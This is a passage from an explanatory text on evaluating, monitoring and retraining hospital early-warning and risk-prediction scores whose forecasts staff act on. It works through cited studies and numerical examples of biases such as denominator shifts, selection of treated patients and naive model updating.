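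The last row shows a *placebo test*, in which the researchers repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the software computed but showed to no one. They found no clear jump at 65. Age and existing illnesses did not jump at the threshold either. These checks make it unlikely that patients just above 65 already differed from those just below.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. The interval for escalations almost reaches zero, and it includes zero if the analysis extends to patients more than 9 points from the threshold. A narrow band contains few patients, but in a wide one a curve in the risk can be mistaken for a jump at the threshold. Two of the three events in the main outcome are also staff decisions. A nurse and doctor who have just met about a patient may feel less need to call the rapid response team, so some of the fall could reflect a change in how staff work. The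 estimated effect on deaths is close to zero, but its interval is too wide to rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm.

Using each patient's highest score causes a subtler problem, because an alert can change later scores. Gallo and colleagues argue that if the response lowered patients' highest scores, the analysis would understate the benefit, since sicker patients would end up just above the threshold. But the analysis can also overstate the benefit. Suppose 100 patients would peak just above 65 whatever staff did, 30 of them need an escalation, and the alerts do nothing for them. Another 25 would have climbed to 80, but a prompt response stops them at 66 and none needs an escalation. The group just above the threshold now has 30 escalations among 125 patients, or 24% instead of 30%, so the analysis wrongly shows a benefit of 6 percentage points for patients at the threshold.

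An unusually large number of patients just above 65 would be a sign of this, and the researchers' test did not find one. But the main analysis had only 350 patients above the threshold, so the test could have missed a modest excess. Using the score at a fixed time, such as 24 hours after admission, and ignoring earlier alerts would be safer. Many patients below the threshold at that time would trigger an alert later, however, which would dilute the measured effect.

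Even a sound estimate applies only near the threshold. Gallo and colleagues note that staff may already recognise patients with much higher scores, and that patients with much lower scores may have little to gain. They suggest moving the threshold and repeating the analysis. The design also works poorly for some scores. NEWS takes only whole numbers, so patients scoring 4 and 5 can differ noticeably. At 5, the rules call for both a review and a change in how often staff take readings.

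### Accurate warnings about school dropout

The Dropout Early Warning System in Wisconsin forecast for schools how likely each middle-school pupil was to graduate from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked its forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders and found an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk.

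The label depended on a cut-off at a graduation probability of 0.785, with a margin of about 0.03 on either side, so the researchers could compare pupils on the two sides of each boundary. The high-risk label gave pupils priority for help, so it should have been what they call a "self-negating prophecy". Near the boundary between high and moderate risk, pupils labelled high-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate than those labelled moderate-risk (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Near the other boundary, pupils labelled moderate-risk were 2.2 points more likely to graduate than those labelled low-risk (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect.

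One reason is that only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the high-risk boundary to be included in the comparison. Reliably detecting an effect of 4.8 points would take about four times as many. The comparison also estimates the effect of the high-risk label rather than the effect of receiving help. Schools could also see the underlying probabilities, and a counsellor might reasonably treat pupils with nearly identical probabilities alike.

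Schools may also have done little with the labels. The analysis included only districts that logged in to see the forecasts, about two thirds in a given year, but logging in doesn't show that schools acted on them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether pupils got no extra help or got help that didn't work.

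Perdomo and colleagues conclude that finding pupils at risk was never the main difficulty. When they ranked pupils using only data about schools and districts, 68% of those in the highest-risk 11% graduated, compared with 61% when they added data on individuals. They argue that help would benefit either group equally. This assumes that help raises the chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points for every pupil who isn't almost certain to graduate, which the Wisconsin data can't establish.

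The estimate also helps in interpreting calibration. The system consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, as it would if the warnings led to successful help. But white pupils with a forecast of around 35% graduated at a rate of 80%. Even an effect of 11.6 points, the top of the confidence interval, would explain only a quarter of that 45-point gap. Unless help worked far better for pupils well below the boundary, most of the error came from the model.

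### Prompt and slow responders

When every alert is live and there is no usable threshold, some evaluators compare patients whose alerts staff answered quickly with patients whose alerts they answered late or not at all. The best-known example concerns the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning sepsis alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that, at one hospital, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria.

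Adams and colleagues (2022) followed the use of TREWS at five hospitals, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly, and their choices probably depended on the patient. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with textbook sepsis will die, and 20 of 100 patients with a confusing illness, however quickly staff respond. Staff promptly confirm 80 alerts in the first group and 30 in the second. Then 14 of the 110 patients with a prompt response die (13%), against 16 of the other 90 (18%). Mortality is 5 percentage points lower in the prompt group, although responding quickly prevented no deaths.

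Adjusting for age, vital signs and existing illnesses removes this difference only if these variables capture what made some cases confusing. The bias can also run the other way, because staff may respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, which would make a quick response seem harmful. Patients who die or leave before anyone can confirm the alert also distort the estimate, as they did in the cardiac arrest study in the previous section.

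*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* therefore calls the result an association and warns that other differences may remain. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reads it as evidence that acting on the alerts reduced mortality, but the design cannot show that. Even a perfect version of the comparison would measure the value of answering an alert quickly rather than the value of having alerts, since clinicians would have treated some of these patients just as fast without one.

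Delays unrelated to the patient, such as those caused by a software outage or a nurse dealing with several other alerts, would make a fairer comparison. A busy hour can also affect the rest of a patient's care, so outages are the better choice if the hospital has logged enough of them.

### Before and after the launch

A simple comparison of death rates before and after a launch can mislead even when the patients and their care stay the same, because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* studied 172 warnings about high mortality sent to 93 English hospital trusts. On average, monthly deaths rose in the 12 months before a warning and fell directly after it. The hospitals' actions may have caused some of the fall. But the system issues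 warnings after a run of high mortality, which is usually due partly to chance, so deaths would probably have fallen anyway. Similarly, if a hospital buys alerts after a year of unusually many deaths, its deaths will probably fall even if the alerts have no effect.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied COMPOSER, a sepsis model that alerts nurses in two emergency departments in San Diego. They fitted a statistical model to monthly figures from the 705 days before launch, allowing for season, trend, patient numbers and how ill the patients were. They then projected it over the 145 days after launch to estimate what would have happened without the alerts.

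| Patients with sepsis | Died in hospital |
|---|---|
| Before launch (5,065 patients) | 10.3% |
| After launch, projected without alerts | 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%) |
| After launch, observed (1,152 patients) | 9.5% |

The main result is an estimated fall of 1.9 percentage points in the death rate, or 22 lives saved. The observed rate fell by only 0.8 points, and the rest comes from the model's projection that deaths would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible, because the live period ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But the model had to estimate the effects of season, trend and several patient characteristics from about two years of monthly figures. Four more deaths in the live period would have put the observed rate inside the projected interval. Deaths fell clearly at only one of the two hospitals, and both had the alerts, so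 there was no department without them for comparison.

Boussina and colleagues also offer earlier antibiotics as a possible mechanism. Patients received them almost seven hours sooner when nurses answered the alert with "will notify MD immediately" than when they chose "no infection suspected". Nurses presumably chose the first answer for patients who looked infected, so this comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS study.

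Adding wards without alerts improves a before-and-after study considerably, because a change that affected the whole hospital would show up in both groups. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes how Verma and colleagues used this design to evaluate CHARTwatch, the early warning score at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. They compared general-medicine admissions before and after the alerts began, 13,649 in all, and set them against 8,470 admissions to specialist medical units that had no alerts. However, CHARTwatch launched after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which may not have affected general and specialist wards equally.

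The largest recent example is an evaluation of the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 New Jersey hospitals, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. A score above 60 sent a message straight to the rapid response team's phones, according to Pennic (2026) in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports that deaths among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the launch. The share of these patients' stays that included a rapid response team review rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

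Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Pennic takes this as proof that earlier reviews prevent unnecessary transfers, but the same result would occur if the extra reviews had no effect on transfers. A stronger objection to the study concerns who counts as a high-risk patient.

### How alerts change who gets counted

Studies of alerts usually report outcomes among patients who crossed the threshold or had a diagnosis such as sepsis. Live alerts can create a *denominator trap* by changing who belongs to that group, which can change its death rate even if no patient's outcome changes.

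In the ward described earlier, 100 of 1,000 patients cross the threshold before the launch. Of these, 40 deteriorate, as do 10 of the other 900. After the launch, nurses take readings more often, so the software is more likely to catch a brief bad reading. Another 50 patients cross the threshold, 2 of whom deteriorate. Even if the response helps nobody, deterioration among flagged patients falls from 40% to 28% (42 of 150), which looks like a substantial success. Across the whole ward, the number who deteriorate stays at 50 of 1,000.

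Selecting patients by something the alerts can change can also hide a benefit. Suppose the study counts only patients who reach a second, higher level of the score, although staff respond from the first. Under usual care, 50 of the 100 flagged patients reach the higher level and 30 of them deteriorate, or 60%. With live alerts, staff prevent 20 of the 50 from reaching it, including 8 who would have deteriorated. Of the 30 who still reach it, 22 deteriorate, or 73%. The alerts prevented 8 deteriorations, but they appear harmful because the rate among the patients counted is higher.

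Either distortion could have occurred in New Jersey. The Epic index uses nursing assessments among its 31 inputs, so training nurses to pay attention to it could change what they record and, as a result, which patients score above 60. If staff acted on scores in the middle band, 30–59, some patients would never have reached the top band. The health system reports an 18% fall in the odds of death after adjusting for risk, whereas the raw percentages imply 24%, so patients after the launch were probably at somewhat lower risk. The adjustment accounts for only the part of that difference that appears in the records, and it reduces the estimated fall in mortality from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

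Rules that suppress alerts can cause a similar error. At RWJBarnabas, the software sends no message for patients receiving comfort care, many of whom are dying. Suppose 1,000 patients score above 60 before launch and 231 die, including 45 of the 50 on comfort care. If the patients after launch were similar and an evaluator excluded those on comfort care only from that period, the death rate would fall from 23.1% to 19.6% (186 of 950) with no change in care. The exclusions must be the same in both periods.

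Alerts could change which patients COMPOSER's evaluation counted as having sepsis, because its definition requires a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. The departments recorded 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before the launch and 7.9 a day afterwards, or about 110 more than expected over the 145 days. Suppose these extra patients had mild cases that staff would previously have missed, and 2 of them died. If the other 1,042 patients died at the old rate of 10.3%, the overall rate would be 9.5%, which matches the observed rate.

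More patients may have had sepsis that winter, and some evidence suggests that the increase was not due to dilution by mild cases. The median organ-function score was the same in both periods, and the shares of patients on a ventilator or on drugs to support blood pressure hardly changed. But adding one mild case for every nine others would barely move a median, and 1,152 patients are too few to detect a small change in the shares. Boussina and colleagues did not examine how the alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

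Staff who respond to an alert may turn a patient around before the score reaches a higher level, so a comparison of patients at that higher level would miss the ones they helped. One of the two main ways to avoid this problem is to enter patients when they first cross the alert threshold, using scores computed identically in both groups, as Escobar and colleagues did. This works because an alert cannot prevent the crossing that triggers it. It does not help if launching the alerts changes how often nurses take readings. Escobar and colleagues' comparison was also slightly uneven, because they scored patients in hospitals with live alerts at each real alert as well as every hour, which gave those patients an extra chance to enter the flagged group.

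The other is to compare all patients, flagged or not. Alerts can't change how many people are admitted to the ward, at least in the short run, so they don't distort the denominator. This comparison also captures any harm to unflagged patients. On the CHARTwatch wards, for example, charge nurses used the scores when assigning patients to nurses, which could leave less time for patients without an alert. But the estimate is less precise. The San Diego departments see about 100,000 patients a year, or 40,000 in 145 days, so saving 22 lives would lower the overall death rate by about one death per 1,800 patients, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. A compromise is to select patients by something recorded before an alert could influence it, such as their vital signs on arrival.

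### What to ask of such a study

A reader can first compare the number of patients flagged per 100 admissions in each group. If that number changed when the alerts launched, comparing death rates among flagged patients is not fair until someone explains the change. The study should also state when each patient's follow-up began. If it selected patients by their highest score during the stay, or by a diagnosis that staff made after the alert, it needs a second analysis that doesn't use this later information.

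Outcomes among patients without alerts can help show whether something other than the alerts changed. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes a study by Winslow and colleagues that ran a score silently for ten months, allowed two months for the launch, and then ran it live for ten months. Deaths fell significantly among patients above the threshold, but they also fell among the others, which suggests an effect of training or a general focus on deterioration. In the Kaiser Permanente study, the adjusted risk of death among patients who never crossed the threshold was only 3% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% lower to 2% higher). That is reassuring, although a change in culture that mainly affected the care of very sick patients would also leave this group's risk largely unchanged.

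The estimated benefit should also be small enough for the extra care to have produced it. In New Jersey, rapid response teams reviewed about 12 more patients in every 100 above the threshold. If those patients had the average 23% risk of death and the reviews saved everyone who would otherwise have died, they would have prevented 2.8 deaths per 100 patients. The reported fall was 4.5, or about 3.3 after adjustment. The extra reviews could account for that only if they went to patients at much higher risk than average and were remarkably effective. Earlier reviews of patients whom the teams would have seen anyway may have helped, and RWJBarnabas Health credits staff education and greater awareness along with the alerts. A hospital that buys only the software shouldn't expect the same result.

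Finally, a reader should check which decisions the researchers made before they saw the results. Gallo and colleagues fixed their main outcome in advance, but widened the band around the threshold from 6.09 points to 7 because one outlying value seemed to have influenced the automatic choice. They report both results, and the wider band gave the smaller effect. Escobar and colleagues planned to study deaths within 90 days but switched to 30 because managers wanted an earlier answer. That reason was unrelated to the results, but a 30-day count would miss any deaths that the alerts only postponed beyond that point.

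## Monitoring and retraining a forecast that staff act on

Alerts that helped patients in their first year may later stop helping. Hospitals admit different patients, laboratories change their tests and doctors change their treatments, until the score no longer fits the ward's patients. This can happen quickly. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that the pattern of sepsis alerts changed so much during the first wave of Covid-19 that one hospital switched them off for a time. A hospital can monitor a score for such changes and retrain it, which means refitting it to newer records. Both depend on comparing forecasts with outcomes that staff have already changed by acting on the forecasts.

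### Why the usual checks mislead

A monitor is a statistical procedure that repeatedly checks a score as new patients arrive. When the score seems to have changed, the monitor sends an alarm to the people who maintain the score. A good monitor rarely raises false alarms and soon detects a failing score.

Monitoring accuracy across all patients can both raise false alarms and miss real decay. On the example ward, positive predictive value drops from 40% to 20% as soon as the alerts start working, so the monitor raises an alarm because patients are doing better. Now suppose the ward's patients change, so that only 20 of every 100 flagged patients would deteriorate under usual care, and staff lose faith in the alerts and stop responding. Staff previously prevented half of 40 deteriorations, leaving 20, and now prevent none of 20. Positive predictive value stays at 20%, so the monitor does not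 detect the decay.

Leaving out the treated patients distorts sensitivity and AUC, as before, and the distortion changes with the staff's trust in the score. Suppose staff respond to 20 of every 100 alerts in the first month and to 80 a year later, choosing at random among flagged patients, while the score stays exactly as good as it was:

| Among untreated patients | Staff respond to 20 of 100 alerts | Staff respond to 80 of 100 alerts |
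|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 32 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 44% |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% |

Monitoring sensitivity or AUC would raise a false alarm about a sound score. Positive predictive value stays at 40% because it is calculated only among patients with the same forecast.

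### Checking calibration among patients left to usual care

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), base a monitor on that last row. The monitor checks whether, among patients whom staff left to usual care, the outcome still follows each forecast as often as it used to. This avoids inverse probability weighting, which would require re-estimating staff behaviour whenever it changed. With the TREWS sepsis alerts, for example, how likely clinicians were to engage with an alert depended on their earlier experience of the system.

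Write f for the forecast, A = 0 for a patient left to usual care, and Y(0) for the outcome under usual care. The method works if either of two conditions holds. One is that, among patients with the same forecast, the staff's choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how the patients would have fared without treatment:

Y(0) is independent of A, given f.

If staff also base decisions on age or blood pressure, the monitor can compare patients who match on those too, provided the records include them.

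The other condition allows staff to act on things that nobody recorded, as long as the resulting bias stays the same over time. For each forecast q, the gap

P(Y(0) = 1 | f = q) − P(Y(0) = 1 | f = q, A = 0)

must not change. Suppose the usual-care risk of flagged patients is 40%, but nurses treat those who look worst, so only 25% of the untreated ones deteriorate. The gap is 15 percentage points. If the usual-care risk rises to 50% and the gap stays at 15, the rate among untreated patients rises to 35%. The monitor has both levels wrong but the 10-point rise right, and the rise is what it needs to detect. Because the bias cancels only by subtraction, the monitor must measure changes in percentage points and not in odds.

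If the nurses meanwhile come to rely more on their own observations and the gap widens to 25 points, the untreated rate stays at 25% and the monitor shows no change. Feng and colleagues simulated this kind of failure. In the worst case, where staff changed their habits just as the score decayed, the monitor's chance of detecting the decay fell by 30%. A single event such as a pandemic can change the patients and the staff's habits together, so they seem too optimistic in thinking this coincidence unlikely. They reason that clinicians would have to know exactly when the score went wrong.

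The monitor also needs some untreated patients among those whose forecasts have become unreliable. If all of them are treated, it can't detect the failure, though it won't raise false alarms. In the simulations, staff trusted the score and treated nearly everyone with a forecast above 50%. This had little effect on detection when the risk had shifted for low-risk and high-risk patients alike, but it delayed the alarm substantially when the risk had shifted most for high-risk patients. Feng and colleagues suggest randomising some patients to have no recommendation, where that is ethical.

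### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of forecast errors to help decide when a drift is more than chance. In the simplest case, the forecasts are known to be calibrated at the start, and each untreated patient adds the outcome minus the forecast, Y − f, to the total. A patient with a forecast of 40% adds 0.6 if they deteriorate and subtracts 0.4 if they don't. While the forecasts stay calibrated, the total wanders around zero. If the true risk of patients with a 40% forecast rises to 60%, the total climbs by 0.2 per patient on average, or about 10 after 50 patients.

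Nobody knows in advance when a change will happen, so the chart plots the largest total over any run of patients that ends with the latest one:

C(t) = the maximum, over starting points s, of |the sum of (Yᵢ − fᵢ) from patient s to patient t|.

A long period of good calibration before the change therefore doesn't weaken the evidence. The full version also gives more weight to errors at higher forecasts, which helps it detect a score that has become wrong mainly for the sickest patients.

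The monitor raises an alarm when C(t) crosses a limit. To set the limit, the software simulates many sequences of outcomes for the patients who arrived, assuming that nothing has changed, and chooses a line that only a small share of the simulated charts, such as 10%, ever cross. It updates the limit as each patient arrives, so a change in the mix of untreated patients doesn't trigger an alarm by itself. When the starting calibration is unknown, the monitor estimates it from an initial batch of patients, and false alarms exceed the intended rate if that batch is small.

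Feng and colleagues tried the chart on a calculator of the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 past patients at UCSF. They fitted the calculator to operations from January 2018 to May 2019 and then left it unchanged. They counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. The monitor started in mid-December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The chart began to climb in May 2020, and the monitor raised an alarm late that year.

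The timing fits the pandemic, when different patients were having surgery, the virus had affected many people's health, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The last change is a problem for the method, because Feng and colleagues assumed that treatment depended only on the forecast. If the department had begun treating patients for other reasons, the untreated group would have changed even if the calculator had not. The test also used old records of a calculator that was not guiding treatment, so it shows that the chart can detect a real shift, but not how well the chart works when staff act on the forecasts.

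They then refitted the calculator after every 10 patients, using 40% of the data for refitting and the other 60% for monitoring. Without this split, the same outcomes would be used both to refit the forecast and to check it. The AUC, which had fallen to 0.59 early in the pandemic, recovered to 0.63, and the monitoring detected no loss of calibration. Monitoring of the refitted calculator began only in October 2020, after the first upheaval, so this was an easier test than the unchanged calculator had faced.

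### Choosing what to monitor

A hospital can monitor several kinds of accuracy, and its choice affects how soon it learns of a failure. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared the options for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. The clinician sees the forecast and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment within five days, and the model gives a forecast for each choice. The researchers defined failure in three ways, two of which use predictive values, such as the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the outcome.

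| What the monitor checks | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above set limits | Easy to explain | Slow to notice a failure among a minority of patients |
| Predictive values stay above set limits in each chosen subgroup | Can catch a failure in one of those subgroups | Needs the right subgroups and more data at the start |
| Forecasts are not over-confident, meaning more extreme than the true risk, in any subgroup | Needs no weights | An alarm is harder to interpret, and may reflect a small error that was there from the start |

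They ran each check on two kinds of data. In one, clinicians chose freely which patients to follow up, and in the other, patients were assigned to follow-up at random with known probabilities. They also ran a naive monitor that ignored the effect of follow-up on readmission. In 12 simulated settings, the model became inaccurate from the 500th patient onwards, for all patients or only some, as their true risk rose by 10 or 20 points.

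The check for over-confidence was consistently the quickest of the methods that accounted for treatment. The naive monitor was the fastest of all when the model failed for everybody, but only because predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began acting on the forecasts. In other settings it was among the slowest. A hospital that had seen only the first result would wrongly conclude that the naive monitor worked best.

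Random assignment sped up detection when the model had become wrong about patients who got follow-up, because few patients got it when clinicians chose freely, but slowed detection when the model had become wrong about patients who didn't. For this model, Feng and colleagues favour checking for over-confidence on ordinary records. That advice depends on the records containing the clinicians' reasons for their choices, which was guaranteed in the simulation but can't be in a hospital. A failure confined to patients whom clinicians nearly always treat the same way would still be hard to detect.

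### What retraining teaches a model

Refitting a model to recent records after an alarm is called *naive updating* if the model's own alerts shaped those records. Suppose the example ward's score flags patients mainly for fast breathing, and the staff's response prevents 39 of the 40 deteriorations that would otherwise occur among 100 such patients. In that year's records, 1 of the 100 deteriorates, about the same rate as among everyone else. A model fitted to these records will give fast breathing almost no weight. Once the ward installs it, the alerts for fast breathing stop, and 40 of the next 100 such patients deteriorate.

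Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) give a similar example with emergency admissions in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. Doctors learn from a score that a certain drug raises the risk, so they take patients off it and admissions fall. If the next version pairs the patients' old prescriptions with their new outcomes, the drug looks safer than it is. It is easy to mistake the model's errors for a sign that the world has drifted, when the model's own use caused them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in their survey, *Performative Prediction*, that this effect often appears as a shift in the data.

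Repeated refitting can have two different results, depending on how sharply staff react to the forecast. Suppose that, of 100 similar patients, 50 would deteriorate if none were treated and 10 if all were, and that staff treat patients only when the forecast prompts them to. On the cautious ward, the share of patients treated rises in proportion to the forecast and reaches 100% when the forecast is 60%. On the abrupt ward, staff treat nobody when the forecast is 20% or lower, everybody when it is 40% or higher, and a steadily rising share in between. Each new version of the model forecasts the deterioration rate observed under the previous version.

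| Version of the model | Cautious ward: forecast | Cautious ward: patients who deteriorate | Abrupt ward: forecast | Abrupt ward: patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 17% | 50% | 10% |
| First refit | 17% | 39% | 10% | 50% |
| Second refit | 39% | 24% | 50% | 10% |
| Third refit | 24% | 34% | 10% | 50% |
| Long run | 30% | 30% | swings for ever | swings for ever |

Liley and colleagues prove that, in general, if a higher forecast always brings a stronger response, exactly one forecast matches the actual risk after staff have acted on it. On both wards that forecast is 30%. Whether repeated refitting reaches it depends on how steeply the actual risk falls as the forecast rises. On the cautious ward, each extra point of forecast lowers the risk by two thirds of a point, so the errors shrink with every refit. On the abrupt ward, each extra point lowers the risk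 by two points when the forecast is around 30%, and the model ends up alternating between two values. Alerts that fire at a threshold are closer to the abrupt ward.

When staff act on a forecast, they change the records used to fit the next model, which can lead a hospital to reject a better one. In a simulated example, Liley and colleagues replaced a crude model, which had only two levels of risk, with a more accurate kind. When nobody acted on the forecasts, the crude model's average error was 12 percentage points and the better model's was 6. But once staff had acted on the crude model, a better model fitted to the resulting records had an average error of about 22 points. Managers who compared this with the crude model's original 12 would go back to the crude model. Liley and colleagues advise fitting both kinds to the same records before making that decision.

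A study by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, tried to gauge the damage using 130,000 intensive care admissions. As University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains, the admissions came from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the researchers simulated what would happen if doctors acted on forecasts of death or acute kidney injury. ACP Internist gives the results:

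| Simulated use | Effect |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a model of death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9–39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses a model of kidney injury, then builds a new model of death | The new model loses 8–15% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

HealthDay (2023) reports that the researchers held sensitivity at 90% in the first case, so a retrained model would still catch nine in ten deaths but raise more false alarms. The ranges are wide, and their size must depend on how often the simulated doctors acted and how well the treatment worked. The second row matters even for hospitals that have never retrained a model. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so records from a hospital with a kidney alert are already unreliable for building a model that predicts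 death.

Regulation can reduce the problem or make it worse. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting developers update approved software as needed if they monitored its performance, while the European rules of the time treated each updated score as a new tool. Liley and colleagues warned that the American proposal was potentially seriously flawed, since a developer could follow it and still update naively. Monitoring accuracy across all patients would make this worse, because measured accuracy would fall when staff acted on alerts and prevented the predicted outcomes, and that fall would prompt the harmful refit.

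### Forecasts that predict their own effect

Juan Perdomo and three colleagues named the field of performative prediction in a 2020 paper. The paper's central idea is the *stable point*, the counterpart of Grunberg and Modigliani's self-consistent forecast. A model is at a stable point if refitting it on data collected while staff act on its forecasts produces the same model. The 30% forecast on the cautious ward is a stable point.

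A stable forecast can leave patients worse off, even though staff may well trust a score more if it doesn't keep changing. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, make this point about QRISK3, a British score for cardiovascular risk, using the same pair of risks, 50% untreated and 10% treated. The stable forecast might be 30%, which prompts a milder treatment than a 50% risk calls for, and the patient's actual risk then stays at 30%. On the cautious ward, only 17 of 100 patients deteriorated under the original 50% forecast, which made it look three times too high. Under the stable forecast, 30 of 100 deteriorate, exactly as predicted.

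Some of that difference comes from extra treatment, which the hospital may not be able to provide. Liley and colleagues therefore compared forecasts that led to the same total amount of intervention. In their example, 42.8% of people had the outcome at the stable point, and 42.3% had it when other forecasts distributed the same amount of intervention differently. The gain is small, but it shows that a stable forecast does not always make the best use of limited staff.

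In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show that a stable point can also be far from the best even on the forecaster's own measure of error. They propose searching directly for the model with the smallest error once people have reacted to it. Measured by squared error, the best forecast for the cautious ward is 36%, although only 26% of patients would then deteriorate. Its error is smaller than that of the stable forecast, 30%, because it prompts more treatment, which makes deterioration less common and therefore easier to predict. Both forecasts are below the 50% risk under usual care.

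Naive updating does no harm when nobody acts on the forecast, as with a score that surgeons use only to tell patients what to expect. A ward that acts on every alert needs another way to estimate patients' risk under usual care.

### Holdout sets

Liley and colleagues list three solutions to this problem. Developers can model the staff's interventions explicitly, which usually means recording each patient's condition again after the intervention. They can fix in advance what staff must do at each forecast, so that its effect is known, but staff then lose their freedom to decide. Or the hospital can keep a *holdout set*, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom nobody sees a score. Staff treat these patients as they would without the software, and developers fit the next version of the model to this group's outcomes alone. A holdout set resembles the silent arm of a trial, except that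 the hospital draws a new set before each update.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say that flagged patients whom staff happened to leave untreated are no substitute, partly because of selection bias. Feng and colleagues refit models to untreated patients in simulations, but the simulated staff's choices depended only on recorded factors.

How many patients to hold out is a trade-off. With too few, the new model is poor and everyone who relies on it suffers. With too many, a large group goes without a useful score. Let N be the number of people in the period, n the number held out, k₁ the average cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost per person with a score fitted to n people. The total cost is

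ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Extra data improves the model less and less, so k₂(n) falls steeply at first and then flattens. Under these assumptions ℓ(n) has a single minimum, and the best set size is the n at which it occurs. If in doubt, a hospital should err towards a larger set, because each unnecessary patient adds only a small fixed amount to ℓ(n), but too small a set can make the model much worse for everyone else.

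Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also work out how the loss grows with the population size N, counting only the excess over a perfect forecast of usual-care risk. They assume that the true risk drifts gradually and unpredictably, that the model's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the holdout set, and that the loss rises in proportion to that error. The loss has three parts. Holding people out adds about n per update, so more frequent updates increase this part. Error from limited data adds about N/n, and drift adds about N times the interval between updates. The total is smallest when each holdout set grows as N^(1/3) and the interval shrinks as 1/N^(1/3), and all three parts then grow as N^(2/3).

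In a population 1,000 times larger, each holdout set would be 10 times larger and updates would be 10 times as frequent. The total cost would rise 100-fold, so the cost per person would fall to a tenth. If the model is left alone or updated naively, the total cost grows at least in proportion to the population. The lower cost per person depends on updating more often, though. If a health system refits its score every five years whatever its size, the part of its cost that comes from drift still grows in proportion to its population.

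The strong assumption that cost depends on error implies that patients do best when the forecast equals their risk under usual care. That is not true when the patients at highest risk benefit least from treatment, as with the radiotherapy model. The comparison with naive updating is better justified, because a model that gives fast breathing no weight is a poor guide to any treatment.

The worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. Doctors don't give aspirin to everyone because it carries a slight risk, so in the example they give it to the 10% of women at highest forecast risk. In a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, a score refitted every five years would cover about 400,000 pregnancies. The holdout set that minimised the expected number of cases had 10,271 women (90% confidence interval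 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6% of the total, with about 8,170 cases expected over the five years. A second method, which assumes less about the shape of k₂(n), put the best size at 13,313 with almost the same number of cases.

These sizes are rough. The researchers lacked the original data and estimated the learning curve from synthetic records made to resemble it. Their formula also overstates the effect of aspirin. It multiplies the risk of women taking the drug by 0.37, but the trial they cite found that aspirin lowered the risk to 63% of the untreated level. The scale, a few per cent of a large population, probably carries over.

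Holdout sets make more sense for a score that a whole health system shares than for one used on a single ward. If 5% of a ward's 4,000 patients a year deteriorate, collecting the 100 cases recommended for testing a score would mean holding out half a year's admissions. Refitting a model with many inputs would need more.

### The ethical objection

Patients in a holdout set go without a score that the hospital believes is helping. In the pre-eclampsia example, the paper gives the risk without a score as 2.2% in one place and 2.35% in another. Those figures imply that there would be roughly 17 to 32 more cases among the women held out than if they had had the updated score.

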